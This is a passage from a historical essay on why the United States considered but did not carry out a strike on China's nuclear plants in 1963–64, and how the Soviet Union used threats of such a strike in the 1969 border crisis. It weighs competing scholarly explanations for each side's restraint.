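Rathjens's worst case, the loss of two or three large American cities, challenged Johnson's reliance on the asymmetry between the United States and China. Johnson had recognized that even a small Chinese intercontinental force might make Washington hesitate over a minor dispute, but he thought the threat would be weak because China was so unlikely to fire first. The two men disagreed mainly about how much weight to give a disaster that both considered unlikely. Johnson judged Chinese intentions better, but Rathjens was right that an unlikely disaster can still count heavily in a decision.

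Rathjens wanted the government to consider an attack, or at least to discuss one with Moscow. One of his aims was to discourage other countries from building bombs. The Gilpatric committee considered force as part of a radical policy that also included a promise never to use nuclear weapons first, the withdrawal of many tactical weapons from Europe and a blockade of France's Pacific test sites. It rejected the package. In January 1965 it called the spread of nuclear weapons a "grave threat" and recommended an international treaty against it. It also wanted to encourage China to take part in arms control, which meant accepting that China now had the bomb.

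The president was slow to act on the report's advice, partly because the report cast doubt on the multilateral force. Meanwhile, Rusk encouraged secret studies of a "nuclear weapons bank" from which India and perhaps others could draw weapons during a confrontation with China.

### Putting numbers on the choice

The strike inequality from earlier, p × T × h > q × W + C, can show what these disagreements meant. The example below sets the delay, T, at 4.5 years, the midpoint of Johnson's estimate of four to five years in the documents. All the other numbers are assumptions.

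Let h be the harm expected from each year of a nuclear-armed China, measured in units that make h equal to 1 for Johnson. Kennedy called the prospect "intolerable", so suppose he would have put h at 20. Suppose also that a strike had a 5 percent chance (q) of starting a war that would do 500 units of harm (W), and that it would do 10 units of political harm (C) whatever happened. The expected harm from a strike is then 35 units, with 25 from the risk of war and 10 from the political harm.

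| Chance of hitting the right plants (p) | Gain in Johnson's view | Gain in Kennedy's view |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 0.9 | 18 |
| 50 percent | 2.25 | 45 |
| 80 percent | 3.6 | 72 |

In Johnson's view, the strike would not be worthwhile even if it were certain to succeed and carried no risk of war, because its gain of 4.5 units would be less than the political damage. In Kennedy's view, it would be worthwhile if the chance of hitting the right plants were above about 39 percent. Assuming a delay of four or five years does not change any of the six results.

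The harm avoided, h, therefore decides the result. The chances of success and of war matter only to someone who already sees the bomb roughly as Kennedy did. With an 80 percent chance of success, Kennedy could accept a risk of war up to about 12 percent. If he thought the bomb was only five times as bad as Johnson did, even certain success would bring a gain of just 22.5 units, too little to justify an attack.

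These results depend on C, the political damage from a strike, being large. If C were zero, a strike with even odds of success would be worthwhile in Johnson's view too, as long as the chance of war was below about one in 220. But few people in Washington expected no political damage, and nobody could measure the risk of war that precisely.

The case for a strike is weaker than it looks in the table, because bombing Lanzhou after April 1964 would probably not have prevented the political shock of a Chinese test. Kennedy feared that shock as well as the weapons that would follow. If half the harm he feared came from the test, h would fall from 20 to 10. The strike would then gain 36 units with an 80 percent chance of success, barely enough to outweigh the harm from the strike itself, and 22.5 with even odds.

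### What happened after 1964

China's later conduct mostly supports Johnson's estimate of the harm. Burr and Richelson find that the bomb did not lead to a Chinese onslaught against neighboring countries. The Nautilus Institute's *1967 CINCPAC China assessment* reports that the commander of American forces in the Pacific thought Chinese leaders were unlikely to start anything that could lead to a major confrontation with the United States. His command's view of China's aims had not softened a year later, when it described Chinese policy as "militant, aggressive," according to the institute's *1968 CINCPAC China assessment*.

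After it had the bomb, China fought Soviet troops on their common border in 1969 and invaded Vietnam in 1979. But it didn't use nuclear weapons in either conflict, and Johnson had predicted that it would continue to take limited military action on its borders. The 1969 fighting fits his analysis less well, because the opponent was a nuclear superpower.

The most alarming forecast was badly wrong. Nine days before the test, a Pentagon office predicted that by 1975 China would be able to destroy San Francisco, Chicago, New York and Washington. By 1980, it said, Americans would have to think in terms of 100 million deaths whenever a serious conflict with China threatened. The institute's *1974 CINCPAC China assessment* reports that China had 87 launchers for surface-to-surface missiles that year, mostly of shorter range, and that American officers did not expect a full-range intercontinental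 missile before 1977. Burr notes that over the following decades China built a relatively small force meant to deter attack.

Rathjens had a better case on the spread of nuclear weapons. Both he and Johnson had foreseen that a Chinese bomb would put pressure on India. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and the Chinese test was probably one of the reasons for its program. Neither Taiwan nor Japan built a bomb, although Taiwan began a weapons program in 1967, according to the Nautilus Institute's introduction to *Military Aspects of a Study of the Implications of a Communist Chinese Nuclear Capability*.

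It is much less clear that a strike would have prevented India's test. A delay of four to five years would have moved China's first test to 1968 or 1969, still well before India's in 1974. India had also lost a border war with China in 1962, when neither had the bomb. A strike might have slowed India's work for a while, but it might also have led other governments to hide their plants or finish their bombs sooner. India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the Gilpatric committee had wanted and which opened for signature in 1968.

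## Did the Soviet Union intend to attack China's nuclear facilities in 1969?

Historians have found no Soviet order to attack China's nuclear plants in 1969, and no sign that the leadership came close to giving one. Their evidence is thin because the central archives in Moscow and Beijing are hard to access. They do know that Soviet officials repeatedly raised the idea with foreigners that year, and that Chinese leaders came to expect an attack within days and fled Beijing in October.

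The Soviet Union and China had been allies since 1950, but by the early 1960s they were quarreling over communist doctrine and their border. China held that tsarist Russia had forced the border treaties on it, and it claimed hundreds of islands in the Amur and Ussuri rivers. According to *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010), the two sides came close to a settlement in 1964. Soviet negotiators accepted a line along the main river channel, which would have given China about 400 islands, but Moscow would not sign until the remaining disputes were settled. That July Mao Zedong told visiting Japanese socialists that China had yet to present its bill for the much larger lands Russia had taken around Vladivostok and Khabarovsk, and Moscow called its delegation home.

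Khrushchev answered Mao on 15 September 1964, the day Johnson's advisers decided to ask Moscow about joint action against China. He told another Japanese delegation that if anyone forced war on the Soviet Union, it would fight with all its means, "even unlimited" ones. He said an aggressor would die in such a war, but that he would never want to use these weapons. Mao later dismissed the exchange as two men firing blanks. He probably did not take the threat very seriously, because the Soviets had few troops and no tactical nuclear weapons near the border. Khrushchev lost power a month after his statement, two days before China's first nuclear test.

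Khrushchev's successors, the party leader Leonid Brezhnev and the premier Alexei Kosygin, built up their forces on the border. The CIA counted 14 Soviet divisions there in 1965, only two of them ready for combat, and between 27 and 34 in 1969, about half of them ready. From 1967 the Soviets also deployed mobile nuclear missiles with a range of 500 miles. China had about 59 divisions in the area, but they were lightly armed and mostly moved on foot. The CIA estimated that China had fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers. Mao told an Australian communist in November 1968 that with so little nuclear weaponry, China "cannot be counted as a nuclear country".

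### Two battles on a river island

In January 1968 a skirmish on a frozen river killed four Chinese, the first deaths after years of scuffles between border guards. That August the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia and then claimed a right to intervene in other socialist countries. Chinese leaders feared that China might be next. Early in 1969 Mao approved an ambush on Zhenbao, an uninhabited and often flooded island in the Ussuri River.

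About 300 Chinese soldiers hid on the island during the night of 1 March. The next morning Soviet guards walked out to order a Chinese patrol off the ice, as they had often done, and the Chinese opened fire. Gerson gives the Soviet foreign ministry's figure of 31 Soviet dead, while *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr, 2001) puts it at about 50. On 15 March the Soviets probably started a second and larger battle, using dozens of tanks and armored carriers, some 10,000 artillery rounds and a rocket launcher they had never used in combat. *Restoring Chaos to History* (Lüthi, 2012) reports that they still failed to drive the Chinese off the island, and counts at least 91 Soviet dead in total and 30 Chinese.

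Most historians think Mao wanted to deter the Soviets with one brief, forceful attack, and that he miscalculated. China, which had only a handful of nuclear bombs, had attacked a country with thousands, so Soviet leaders could reasonably wonder what it would do with a larger arsenal.

### Offers and threats

Within hours of the second battle, a Soviet radio station told Chinese listeners in Mandarin that Soviet rockets had practically unlimited range and that Mao had nothing to match them. On 21 March Moscow radio denied that anyone had made nuclear threats. The same day Kosygin tried to telephone Mao. The Chinese operator called him a "revisionist element" and hung up, which shocked Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier.

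The Soviets proposed border talks on 29 March and again on 11 April. China replied to the second proposal by asking the Soviets to calm down. Zhou had told Mao that Moscow was making "an empty show of strength", and both men were busy with a party congress. On 24 May China finally agreed to negotiate, on condition that Moscow first admit that the old treaties were unequal. The Soviets had refused to admit this in 1964 because it would have weakened their legal claim if the talks failed.

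Moscow increased the pressure during the summer. Soviet bomber units moved from the west of the country to Siberia and Mongolia, where their crews practiced attacks on Chinese nuclear sites. On 13 August Soviet troops with tanks and helicopters ambushed a Chinese force on the border of Xinjiang and killed 38 soldiers. The Soviets also announced that a former deputy commander of their strategic rocket forces had taken charge of the Far Eastern military district.

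Gerson thinks Moscow followed a single strategy, offering talks and making threats so that China would accept them. Lüthi doubts that any of the governments involved had a strategy. He associates the hard line with Brezhnev and the army, and the offers with Kosygin. The division cannot have been very neat, because one of the first hints of a nuclear strike came from Kosygin's son-in-law, Jermen Gvishiani. That spring he and a Soviet nuclear specialist told people in Boston that the Soviet Union would eventually have to destroy China's nuclear arsenal, even if it took nuclear weapons.

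### Davydov's question

On 18 August 1969 Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working under cover as a diplomat, had lunch in Washington with William Stearman, a Vietnam specialist in the State Department's intelligence bureau. Davydov said the attack in Xinjiang was meant to show the Chinese that they could not go on provoking the Soviet Union. He then asked "point blank" what the United States would do if the Soviets attacked and destroyed China's nuclear installations. According to Burr, he suggested that this would solve one problem of nuclear proliferation.

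Stearman, who had not expected the question, said he could not predict exactly what his government would do. He thought it would view a major conflict between the two countries "with considerable concern" and would certainly want to stay out.

Soviet representatives also sounded out communist parties abroad, including those of Italy, Finland and Australia. The Australian party was alarmed enough to write to other parties warning them of war. On 27 August the CIA's director, Richard Helms, told reporters that Moscow had been asking communist governments in Eastern Europe how they would react to an attack on China's nuclear program. He did not mention that the Soviets had asked Washington too. Such an attack would have been preventive, since nobody expected an imminent Chinese nuclear attack, although American officials called it preemptive.

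In September, the Soviet military attaché in Tehran said Moscow would not hesitate to use nuclear weapons if China attacked with major forces. This was a threat to answer an invasion, not to bomb nuclear plants in peacetime. The same month, Soviet official Arkady Shevchenko told an American diplomat at the United Nations that the Chinese were wrong to think the Kremlin would shrink from using "larger-than-tactical nuclear weapons".

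The way the Soviets asked how Nixon would react suggests that they meant the question as a threat to China. If Moscow had needed an answer, it could have asked through Dobrynin, still its ambassador, who dealt directly with Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser. Kennedy and Bundy had used similar private channels in 1963. In 1969, a junior diplomat put the question to a Vietnam specialist, and other officials raised it with foreign communists who were likely to pass it on. These approaches were unlikely to produce a reliable answer or stay secret, but they were well suited to frightening Beijing while allowing Moscow to deny everything.

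### What the soundings did in Beijing

Chinese leaders had dismissed radio threats in March, but Gerson thinks the soundings convinced them that Moscow was serious, because they reasoned that it would not discuss a specific attack with other governments unless it meant to carry it out. He writes that they ordered preparations for war as soon as they learned of Helms's briefing.

The dates fit this explanation badly. The first of the two orders Gerson cites, which set up a group under Zhou to prepare for air raids and evacuate the cities, has the same date as the briefing. Beijing is twelve hours ahead of Washington, so the order was probably issued before the briefing. Chinese officials had also read about the soundings two months earlier, since a Chinese statement on 26 June cited an American newspaper's report of them. On 5 August a Chinese official in Hong Kong said the Soviets were "foolish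 enough" to try to destroy China's nuclear installations.

The ambush of 13 August, which Gerson also considers important, probably explains the first order better. On 11 July four senior marshals had told the leadership that a major Soviet attack was unlikely soon and that talk in the Western press of a nuclear strike was mostly an empty threat. Mao apparently agreed with them, and the ambush took him by surprise. Helms's briefing may then have confirmed a fear he already had.

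The second order, of 28 August, mobilized the border provinces. It also required rival political factions to stop fighting and workers to return to their jobs. American analysts noticed that the threat of war was useful to a government trying to end the disorder of the Cultural Revolution. But Chinese leaders' behavior over the next two months suggests that they did fear war.

### How Washington responded

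American officials disagreed about how seriously to take Davydov. In 1967 an analyst on the National Security Council staff had concluded that Moscow would not dare attempt a "nuclear tonsillectomy" on China. By 12 August 1969 the intelligence agencies saw "some chance" of a strike. Four days later Allen Whiting, the China specialist who had correctly expected a Chinese nuclear test in October 1964, warned Kissinger that an attack was becoming more likely. In late August American intelligence saw the Soviet air force in the Far East stop flying, which air forces sometimes do to prepare their planes for an attack.

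Secretary of State William Rogers was calmer, telling Nixon on 10 September that Davydov was too junior to know what Soviet leaders were planning. Rogers put the chance of a strike at "substantially less than fifty-fifty", which could still have meant a considerable risk of war. Kissinger disagreed with the State Department, noting that the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly", though he added that this did not mean they intended to attack.

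Officials also disagreed about whether an attack would be bad for the United States. William Hyland, a Soviet specialist on Kissinger's staff, wrote that a limited war would be "by no means a disaster" and might solve the problem of China's nuclear weapons. Kissinger called his analysis first-rate. But academic advisers to the State Department thought a Soviet attack would strengthen Mao at home and unsettle Asia and Europe, and they urged the government to avoid any "whiff of collusion" with Moscow. Elliot Richardson, the under secretary of state, made that point in a public speech a few days later.

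The US government settled on neutrality. Kissinger wanted to lean toward China within that policy because he and Nixon were already looking for a way to open relations with Beijing. In late September he warned Nixon that Moscow might be using the soundings to make the Chinese think Washington was a partner in Soviet plans. He asked for instructions for American diplomats to deplore reports of a planned Soviet strike. Nixon initialed the request, but Burr could not establish whether anyone sent the instructions.

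Washington therefore expressed concern to Moscow, but there is no record that it threatened to act. In June a State Department official had told a Soviet diplomat that a full-scale war could endanger much of the world's population, which Burr reads as a tacit warning. Stearman's answer to Davydov was about as mild. A White House planning group recommended raising the alert level of American forces, but only if the Soviets used nuclear weapons on China. In his memoirs Kissinger wrote that Washington could not ignore a Soviet attack, but that the American public would not support a direct challenge to Moscow.

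### Did Nixon save China?

A more dramatic story appeared in 2010 in *Historical Reference*, a magazine published by the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper. O'Neill retold it for readers in Hong Kong in *Nixon intervention saved China from Soviet nuclear attack*. In this version, Kissinger told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would launch nuclear missiles at 130 Soviet cities as soon as the first Soviet missile flew toward China.

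Gerson found nothing in the available American archives to support the story and much that contradicts it. American officials were arguing over whether to deplore newspaper reports, so they had plainly not just threatened to destroy the Soviet Union. Nixon had no alliance with China and barely any contact with it, and he was fighting an unpopular war in Vietnam. The magazine seems more reliable on what happened inside China, since its account of leaders leaving Beijing agrees with Gerson's. Its claim about the American threat deserves very little weight unless someone produces a document to support it.

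The journalist Patrick Tyler has argued that Nixon's government was willing to accept a Soviet attack on China in return for help in ending the Vietnam War, a thesis Burr calls controversial. Hyland's memorandum shows that at least one official saw advantages in such an attack, but the policy of neutrality did not amount to consent.

The United States put nuclear forces on alert in October 1969, and the purpose is still uncertain. In *Increased Readiness Posture* (1969), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's order to the bomber command, the chairman asked for measures, starting on 13 October, that the Soviets would notice but not find threatening. The chairman did not know what the alert was for. State Department historians with full access to the classified files could not determine its purpose either, according to the Federation of American Scientists article *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains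 a Mystery*.

Nixon may have ordered the alert to frighten Moscow into pressing North Vietnam to make peace. The National Security Archive takes this view in its account of the alert, which it says lasted until 30 October. Nixon may instead have wanted to deter a Soviet strike on China. Kissinger's memoirs say vaguely that the United States "raised our profile somewhat" to show that it was not indifferent to the Soviet threats, and he may have meant the alert. But China had already agreed to negotiate by 13 October, so an alert to protect it would have come late. This makes the Vietnam explanation more likely. Either way, the alert does not explain Soviet restraint, because the CIA reported on 27 October that it had seen no sign of acute concern in Moscow.

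### The airport meeting

On 6 September Kosygin was in Hanoi for the funeral of Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, and asked his hosts to tell the Chinese that he wanted to meet. Mao hesitated for several days before agreeing. Some Chinese leaders feared that the Soviet plane would be full of commandos, a trick the Soviets had used in Czechoslovakia, so Mao sent extra troops to the airport.

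When Kosygin and Zhou met on 11 September, Zhou raised the rumors of an attack. He said the Soviets must know how limited China's nuclear forces were, and that the Cultural Revolution kept his government busy enough without a war. But he warned that if the Soviets destroyed China's nuclear bases, China would consider itself at war and fight to the end. Kosygin assured him that the Soviet Union did not want war. Kissinger reported to Nixon in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* that after the meeting, American monitors no longer found attacks on China in the Soviet press or on Soviet radio.

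The relief in Beijing faded when members of the Politburo, the party's top body, studied the minutes and noticed that Kosygin had never specifically ruled out a nuclear strike. They also learned that no senior official had met him at the airport when he got home, and concluded that he might not have been speaking for his government. On 16 September a London newspaper printed an article by Victor Louis, a Soviet citizen with close ties to the KGB. He wrote that Soviet nuclear weapons were aimed at China's nuclear facilities, and that if the Soviets attacked the test site at Lop Nur, the world would learn of it only afterward. Mao and his defense minister, Lin Biao, decided that Kosygin's visit had been a smokescreen.

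China carried out its first underground nuclear test on 22 September according to the State Department, or 23 September according to Gerson, and tested a hydrogen bomb on the 29th. It had never before held two tests so close together, and some scholars read them as a warning to Moscow. Gerson doubts this because Beijing usually boasted about its tests but waited until October to announce these. Between the two tests, Kosygin wrote to Zhou to propose formal border talks, and Zhou suggested that they begin in Beijing on 20 October.

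### The alert of 18 October

The agreement to negotiate made Chinese leaders more afraid. Lin expected the Soviets to attack on 1 October, China's national day. He had aircraft moved away from Beijing, obstacles placed on runways and airport workers armed. He wanted to drain a large reservoir near the capital in case the Soviets bombed its dam, until Zhou pointed out that the water would flood dozens of communities. When no attack came, Chinese leaders took the quiet as evidence that one was still coming.

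Chinese leaders next expected a Soviet attack when the Soviet negotiators arrived. Mao and Lin thought the delegation's plane might be carrying nuclear weapons. Mao remarked that a single atomic bomb could kill many of the leaders if they all stayed in Beijing, and the party told them to leave by 20 October. Mao went to Wuhan and Lin to Suzhou, while senior officers and officials moved into shelters in the hills west of the capital.

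On 18 October, without Mao's advance approval, Lin ordered the armed forces to disperse their heavy weapons and the nuclear missile force to prepare for launch. The order included a type of missile that was not yet in service. Gerson calls it the only time China has put its nuclear forces on full alert. One of Lin's aides worried that a single shot could start a world war, and Lin insisted that only Mao could authorize a launch. Lin refused to sleep until the Soviet plane had landed safely.

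Moscow probably wanted its threats of a preventive strike to frighten Beijing, but not so much that China prepared to launch. If Soviet intelligence had detected the preparations, commanders might have believed that China was about to fire and attacked preemptively. American forces were also on alert that week, and neither Moscow nor Beijing had been told why.

The negotiators met on 20 October as planned. Their talks, with many interruptions, lasted for decades.

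### A bluff or a plan?

Gerson concludes that the threats were mainly meant to get China to negotiate. American intelligence agencies reached the same view in 1971, and Maurice Schumann, the French foreign minister, had told Nixon in September 1969 that Moscow was trying to "scare China stiff". The best argument for this reading is that none of the Soviet proposals that Gerson describes included a demand that China stop building or testing nuclear weapons. A government driven mainly by fear of those weapons would presumably have said so, as Kennedy did in 1963, and would not have proposed border talks three days after a Chinese test.

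The case that a strike was a real option depends heavily on Shevchenko, who defected to the United States in 1978 after passing information to the CIA. In his memoir, *Breaking with Moscow*, he writes that after the first battle on Zhenbao the defense minister, Marshal Andrei Grechko, wanted to use nuclear weapons of many megatons to "once and for all get rid of the Chinese threat". Nikolai Ogarkov, another senior officer, argued that this would mean world war. He thought even a limited strike was dangerous, because a few bombs would not defeat so large a country and the Chinese would keep fighting.

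Shevchenko is a weak witness because he was a diplomat outside the Politburo and published his account sixteen years after the events. He also described himself in the memoir as much less hawkish than he sounded in the American cable of September 1969. He may have made himself look better in the memoir, or he may have been repeating threats in 1969 that his superiors wanted Americans to hear. His account of Grechko is still plausible, and Gerson cites other scholarship that supports it. But Grechko reportedly proposed far more than a raid on nuclear plants, so his advice is weak evidence of whether the leadership ever considered the attack that Davydov described.

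The military evidence is ambiguous, because a government that wants others to believe a threat has to take many of the same steps as one that plans to carry it out. Soviet bomber crews practiced strikes on Chinese nuclear sites, and the air force in the Far East stopped flying for a time. The State Department's documents on the period include intelligence reports that Soviet leaders were considering a strike. Gerson thinks Soviet planners probably studied a nuclear strike as one option among several, and may have thought more seriously about a conventional one. The CIA considered a conventional air strike Moscow's most attractive military option.

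American records are also biased. In *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, Kissinger acknowledges that Dobrynin's reports of their talks mention China less often than his own and show little of the constant Soviet worry he recorded. He suggests this is because they were writing for different masters. That may be true, but Kissinger's was a president who wanted to hear that Moscow feared China. In *The 1969 Nuclear Crisis*, Logan and Torigian (2024) say they have hundreds of newly available or unused sources from Albania, India, Italy and several other countries, which may help show what Soviet officials told their foreign contacts.

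On present evidence, the Soviet Union most likely wanted mainly to coerce China, though some soldiers took an attack on its nuclear facilities seriously as a contingency. Lüthi's account of a divided and improvising leadership fits this conclusion. Grechko could have hoped for war and Kosygin for talks, and both could still have found the soundings useful. Burr likewise allows that Davydov may have been trying both to intimidate the Chinese and to test American reactions to real plans.

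### Did the threats work?

Gerson calls the episode a rare success for nuclear compellence. China had ignored or put off Soviet proposals since March and accepted one in September. The CIA thought Beijing had "flinched", because China dropped its demand that Moscow first admit the treaties were unequal. This concession is better evidence that the threats worked than the airport meeting is, because Mao had told Zhou to prepare for negotiations as early as 22 March and may have been willing to talk before the worst of the threats.

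It was still a modest success. China gave up a precondition, which was easy to concede, but no territory or weapons. To explain why nuclear threats seldom achieve more, *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* proposes that they work best when the side making them can seize what it wants and would suffer little from carrying them out. Bombing Lop Nur would not have won the Soviets a border treaty, and it could have drawn them into a long war.

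*Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser, 2026) uses 1969 as one of its two main cases. It distinguishes crises that a state enters knowing the risks from threats that take it by surprise. A state that expects a nuclear threat can avoid the quarrel, so those that go ahead tend to be well matched with their opponents, and nobody can predict who will give way. A state caught by surprise could not have taken the other side's nuclear strength into account beforehand, so that strength should matter more. Gerson's account would put China among the surprised states, because he finds that Chinese leaders planned the ambush on Zhenbao without giving the nuclear balance much thought, and that Moscow brought nuclear weapons into the dispute afterward.

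### What held Moscow back

If the threats were only a bluff, Soviet leaders needed no special reason not to attack. They wanted talks, and they had them by 20 October. If some leaders did want to attack, several things could have stopped them.

Fear of a long ground war was probably the most important reason the Soviet Union did not attack. Most Soviet military specialists thought a first strike would leave China unable to retaliate with nuclear weapons, but they worried about its army. The Trans-Siberian Railroad and the cities of Vladivostok and Khabarovsk lie close to the border. Shevchenko writes that the Politburo was "terrified" of an invasion by millions of Chinese, and some officials in Moscow suggested planting nuclear mines along the frontier. Chinese leaders encouraged this fear by warning that even a raid on their strategic sites would mean war with 700 million people.

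China's threat of war may have been weaker than it sounded. The four marshals planned to wear the Soviets down in a long war on Chinese soil, which would work only if Soviet troops invaded. To respond to an air raid, China would have had to attack across the border with poorly equipped infantry, and that spring Mao had rejected fighting on other countries' territory. But the Soviets did not know this, and Zhou had told Kosygin in person that China would consider itself at war.

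American analysts put more weight on the limits of a strike. They doubted that the Soviets could be sure to destroy every Chinese weapon, and they expected China to rebuild. In the simple test for a preventive strike, p was uncertain, T was limited and q × W could be enormous. A Soviet commander might have accepted the small chance that a missile would survive, but a strike on the plants alone could not have removed the danger permanently.

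Moscow got little encouragement from abroad. Two days after the second battle on Zhenbao, Romania blocked a declaration of solidarity against China at a Warsaw Pact meeting. In June, several communist parties refused to turn a world conference in Moscow against Beijing. Pakistan would not join an Asian security system aimed at China. Washington gave vague answers that offered no prospect of help, and a strike might have pushed China and the United States together faster than Nixon and Kissinger could manage on their own. None of this would have stopped Soviet leaders if they had believed they had to act.

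## Which explanation of restraint fits all three cases?

Scholars and officials have given six main reasons why the United States and the Soviet Union did not attack: the attack would not have worked, it would have brought retaliation or a wider war, it was wrong or politically impossible, the rival's new weapons seemed tolerable, no partner would join, or an easier alternative was available. Most were present to some degree in each case. A reason explains restraint in a given case only if the decision-makers had it in mind and would probably have attacked without it.

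### How much there is to explain

If a government never wanted to attack, its restraint needs no special explanation. Marc Trachtenberg thinks many American officials took preventive war seriously. In the roundtable by Jervis and colleagues, Betts praises him for admitting that his research had proved him wrong about how common such motives were. But Betts also has a "nagging feeling" that Trachtenberg is a bit too sympathetic to the logic, because he explains its appeal at length but never explains as forcefully why the drawbacks outweigh it. Trachtenberg could still be right about how many officials thought this way, even if they were all mistaken.

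Jervis doubts that leaders are as consistent as Trachtenberg makes them out to be, since they often improvise and pursue contradictory policies. This seems true of Kennedy, who looked into bombing China while negotiating a treaty he hoped would restrain it.

*Historical Trends on Preemption* suggests that earlier scholars might have underrated the idea because people prefer not to "sully democracies" by remembering that they planned to start wars. *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?* (Silverstone, 2003) offers some support for this, reporting that Louis Johnson, Truman's secretary of defense, favored preventive war in private discussions in 1950. In June 1954, Eisenhower asked the National Security Council whether the United States should "now get ready to fight the Soviet Union", adding that he had raised the question before and had never done so facetiously.

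The three cases differ in how much restraint there is to explain. Kennedy probably wanted to know whether a strike was possible, and Eisenhower thought about war more than once. Soviet leaders in 1969 may have wanted mainly to frighten China into talks. If so, they mostly succeeded without attacking.

### Doubts that an attack would work

Before the Soviet Union had a bomb, American forces were too weak to attack it decisively. According to Silverstone, Forrestal and Vandenberg recommended during the Berlin crisis of 1948 that Truman consider the Broiler plan, which called for about 100 atomic bombs. The United States had only 50, and 32 bombers that could carry them. Silverstone concludes that America's moral limits "were never truly put to the test" in those years, because there was no workable attack to refuse on principle. By 1949 the arsenal was larger, but Harmon's committee still did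 not expect bombing to make the Soviet Union surrender.

The obstacle was different in 1963–64, when American aircraft could hit the known Chinese plants but Robert Johnson expected China to rebuild them. American analysts made a similar point about a Soviet strike in 1969. Historians are much less certain what Soviet leaders thought about rebuilding, because they have so few of those leaders' records.

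One strategic theory of preventive war would explain the restraint in all three cases by military conditions alone. According to the theory, a state attacks only if it foresees a major shift in the balance of power and can win quickly by maneuver, without a long war of attrition. Critics have cited China as a counterexample, since it was plainly arming and nobody attacked it. Defenders reply that the United States in the early 1960s neither expected a major shift nor had a quick way to win.

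The second half of that reply is stronger than the first. Robert Johnson expected no major shift, but Kennedy did, so whether that condition held depends on whose forecast is used. There was certainly no quick way to defeat China, or the Soviet Union in 1950, or China again in 1969, so on that condition the theory fits every case. It fits the American plans for China least well, because a raid on a few plants was not meant to defeat the country, and a quick victory would have mattered only if China had fought back.

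### Fear of a land war

The retaliation that deterred planners was mostly conventional, even though nuclear weapons were their reason for considering an attack. In 1950 they feared the Soviet army in Europe, in 1963–64 an attack on Taiwan or another war like Korea, and in 1969 China's infantry.

President Johnson feared a Korean-style war, and China's record gave Americans good reason to think it might fight. *China versus the United States*, a book chapter on the years before China had the bomb, describes how Mao sent troops against American forces in Korea in 1950 and shelled islands held by Taiwan in 1954 and 1958. Chinese leaders privately took the American arsenal very seriously, but they intervened in Korea anyway because they thought American troops on their border would be a constant menace. Their forces could not reach the United States and could hardly cross water, but they could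 fight well enough on land near China to force a stalemate.

Burr and Richelson argue that Johnson's complete aversion to a confrontation with China was the most important reason he did not attack its nuclear plants. They see the same motive in his refusal to widen the war in Vietnam and his resistance to Chiang Kai-shek's plans for raids on the mainland. This makes their explanation more convincing than one that applies only to the nuclear plants.

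Kennedy's conduct suggests that a lower risk of war might have changed his decision. The Joint Chiefs had told him, in effect, that Soviet cooperation might keep a strike from growing into a war, and he then asked Moscow to cooperate. He might still have declined to attack if Khrushchev had agreed, but he is unlikely to have worked so hard to reduce a danger that made no difference to him.

By 1954 the United States also had to fear nuclear retaliation. Silverstone lists this first among Eisenhower's reasons for giving up on preventive war, since no American attack could by then prevent a Soviet reply that would kill millions. So fear of a wider war explains American policy toward Moscow both before and after the Soviet arsenal became dangerous, although officials' specific fears changed.

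### Voters, constitutions and conscience

Schweller (1992) argues in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* that no democracy had ever started a preventive war, whereas declining authoritarian states have preferred to fight one. Democracies have instead accommodated the rising state, formed defensive alliances or built up their own strength. In Silverstone's account of the theory, citizens do not want to bear the burden of a war that nobody has forced on them, and they are repelled by killing people on the mere assumption that future safety requires it.

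American opinion in the 1950s fits the theory well. In a Gallup poll of July 1950, weeks after North Korea's invasion, 15 percent of Americans wanted to declare war on the Soviet Union and 79 percent did not. In August 1954, only 13 percent favored fighting while the United States still had the advantage in atomic and hydrogen bombs. Yet two months later, 64 percent said a major war was bound to come sooner or later.

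Most Americans expected a war and still opposed starting it early, rejecting the idea of "better now than later". But the pollsters did not ask why. Some people may have thought an attack immoral, and others may have hoped their prediction was wrong. Silverstone acknowledges this gap in the evidence.

Silverstone thinks Truman rejected preventive war in 1950 on purely moral grounds, as a weapon of dictators. He finds no such moral reaction in Eisenhower, who worried about how the Soviets would reply, what the world would be like after a nuclear victory, and how hard it would be to get Congress to deliberate and vote in secret on a surprise attack. Silverstone is probably too generous about Truman. A president with a strong moral objection and a hopeless military position could easily have mentioned only the moral objection in public.

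In general, Silverstone finds that reluctance to fight preventively is real in the United States but neither dominant nor stable. According to the publisher's description, his later book, *Preventive War and American Democracy*, credits a norm against preventive war with "a decisive restraining effect" in the early Cold War and finds no trace of it by the time of the Iraq War. Eisenhower's remarks of 1953 and 1954 make it hard to accept the Carnegie Council's description of the norm as "once unassailable" in its 2007 announcement of the book, also titled *Preventive War and American Democracy*. Silverstone also notes that of the three studies that look most closely at American restraint toward Moscow, two credit both practical and moral reasons and only one puts norms first.

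The norm explains less about 1963–64. In the American documents, officials mostly ask how they could justify a raid on China, and seldom whether it would be wrong. The constitutional obstacle was smaller too. Eisenhower had considered a general war, which Congress would have had to debate, but Kennedy's officials spent months secretly planning air attacks and commando raids without a vote. A democracy can apparently consider a limited strike more easily than a war. The election gave President Johnson another reason for caution, but probably not the main one.

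A norm peculiar to democracies cannot explain restraint in all three cases, because the state considering a strike in 1969 was the Soviet Union. Its leaders faced no competitive election and no free press, and a year earlier they had invaded an allied socialist country. Ogarkov's arguments against Grechko, as Shevchenko reported them, were about world war and the size of China. If autocrats generally prefer to attack rising rivals, Soviet leaders should have been more willing to strike than American leaders, but they also held back. Schweller could answer that the Soviet Union was not yet losing much ground to China, or that one exception does not refute a tendency. Either answer may be right, but Soviet restraint would still need an explanation other than a democratic norm.

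The Soviet Union did face political problems of another kind, because Romania and several communist parties would not side with it against China. An autocracy can care about angry allies even if it has no moral objection to preventive war, so C in the simple test was above zero for Moscow too.

Levy considers the claim that democracies never fight preventive wars too strong, but he finds it plausible that they are less likely to. These three cases give that weaker claim little support. The one autocracy and the one democracy both held back, and three cases are too few to show a modest difference anyway.

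### Learning to live with the bomb

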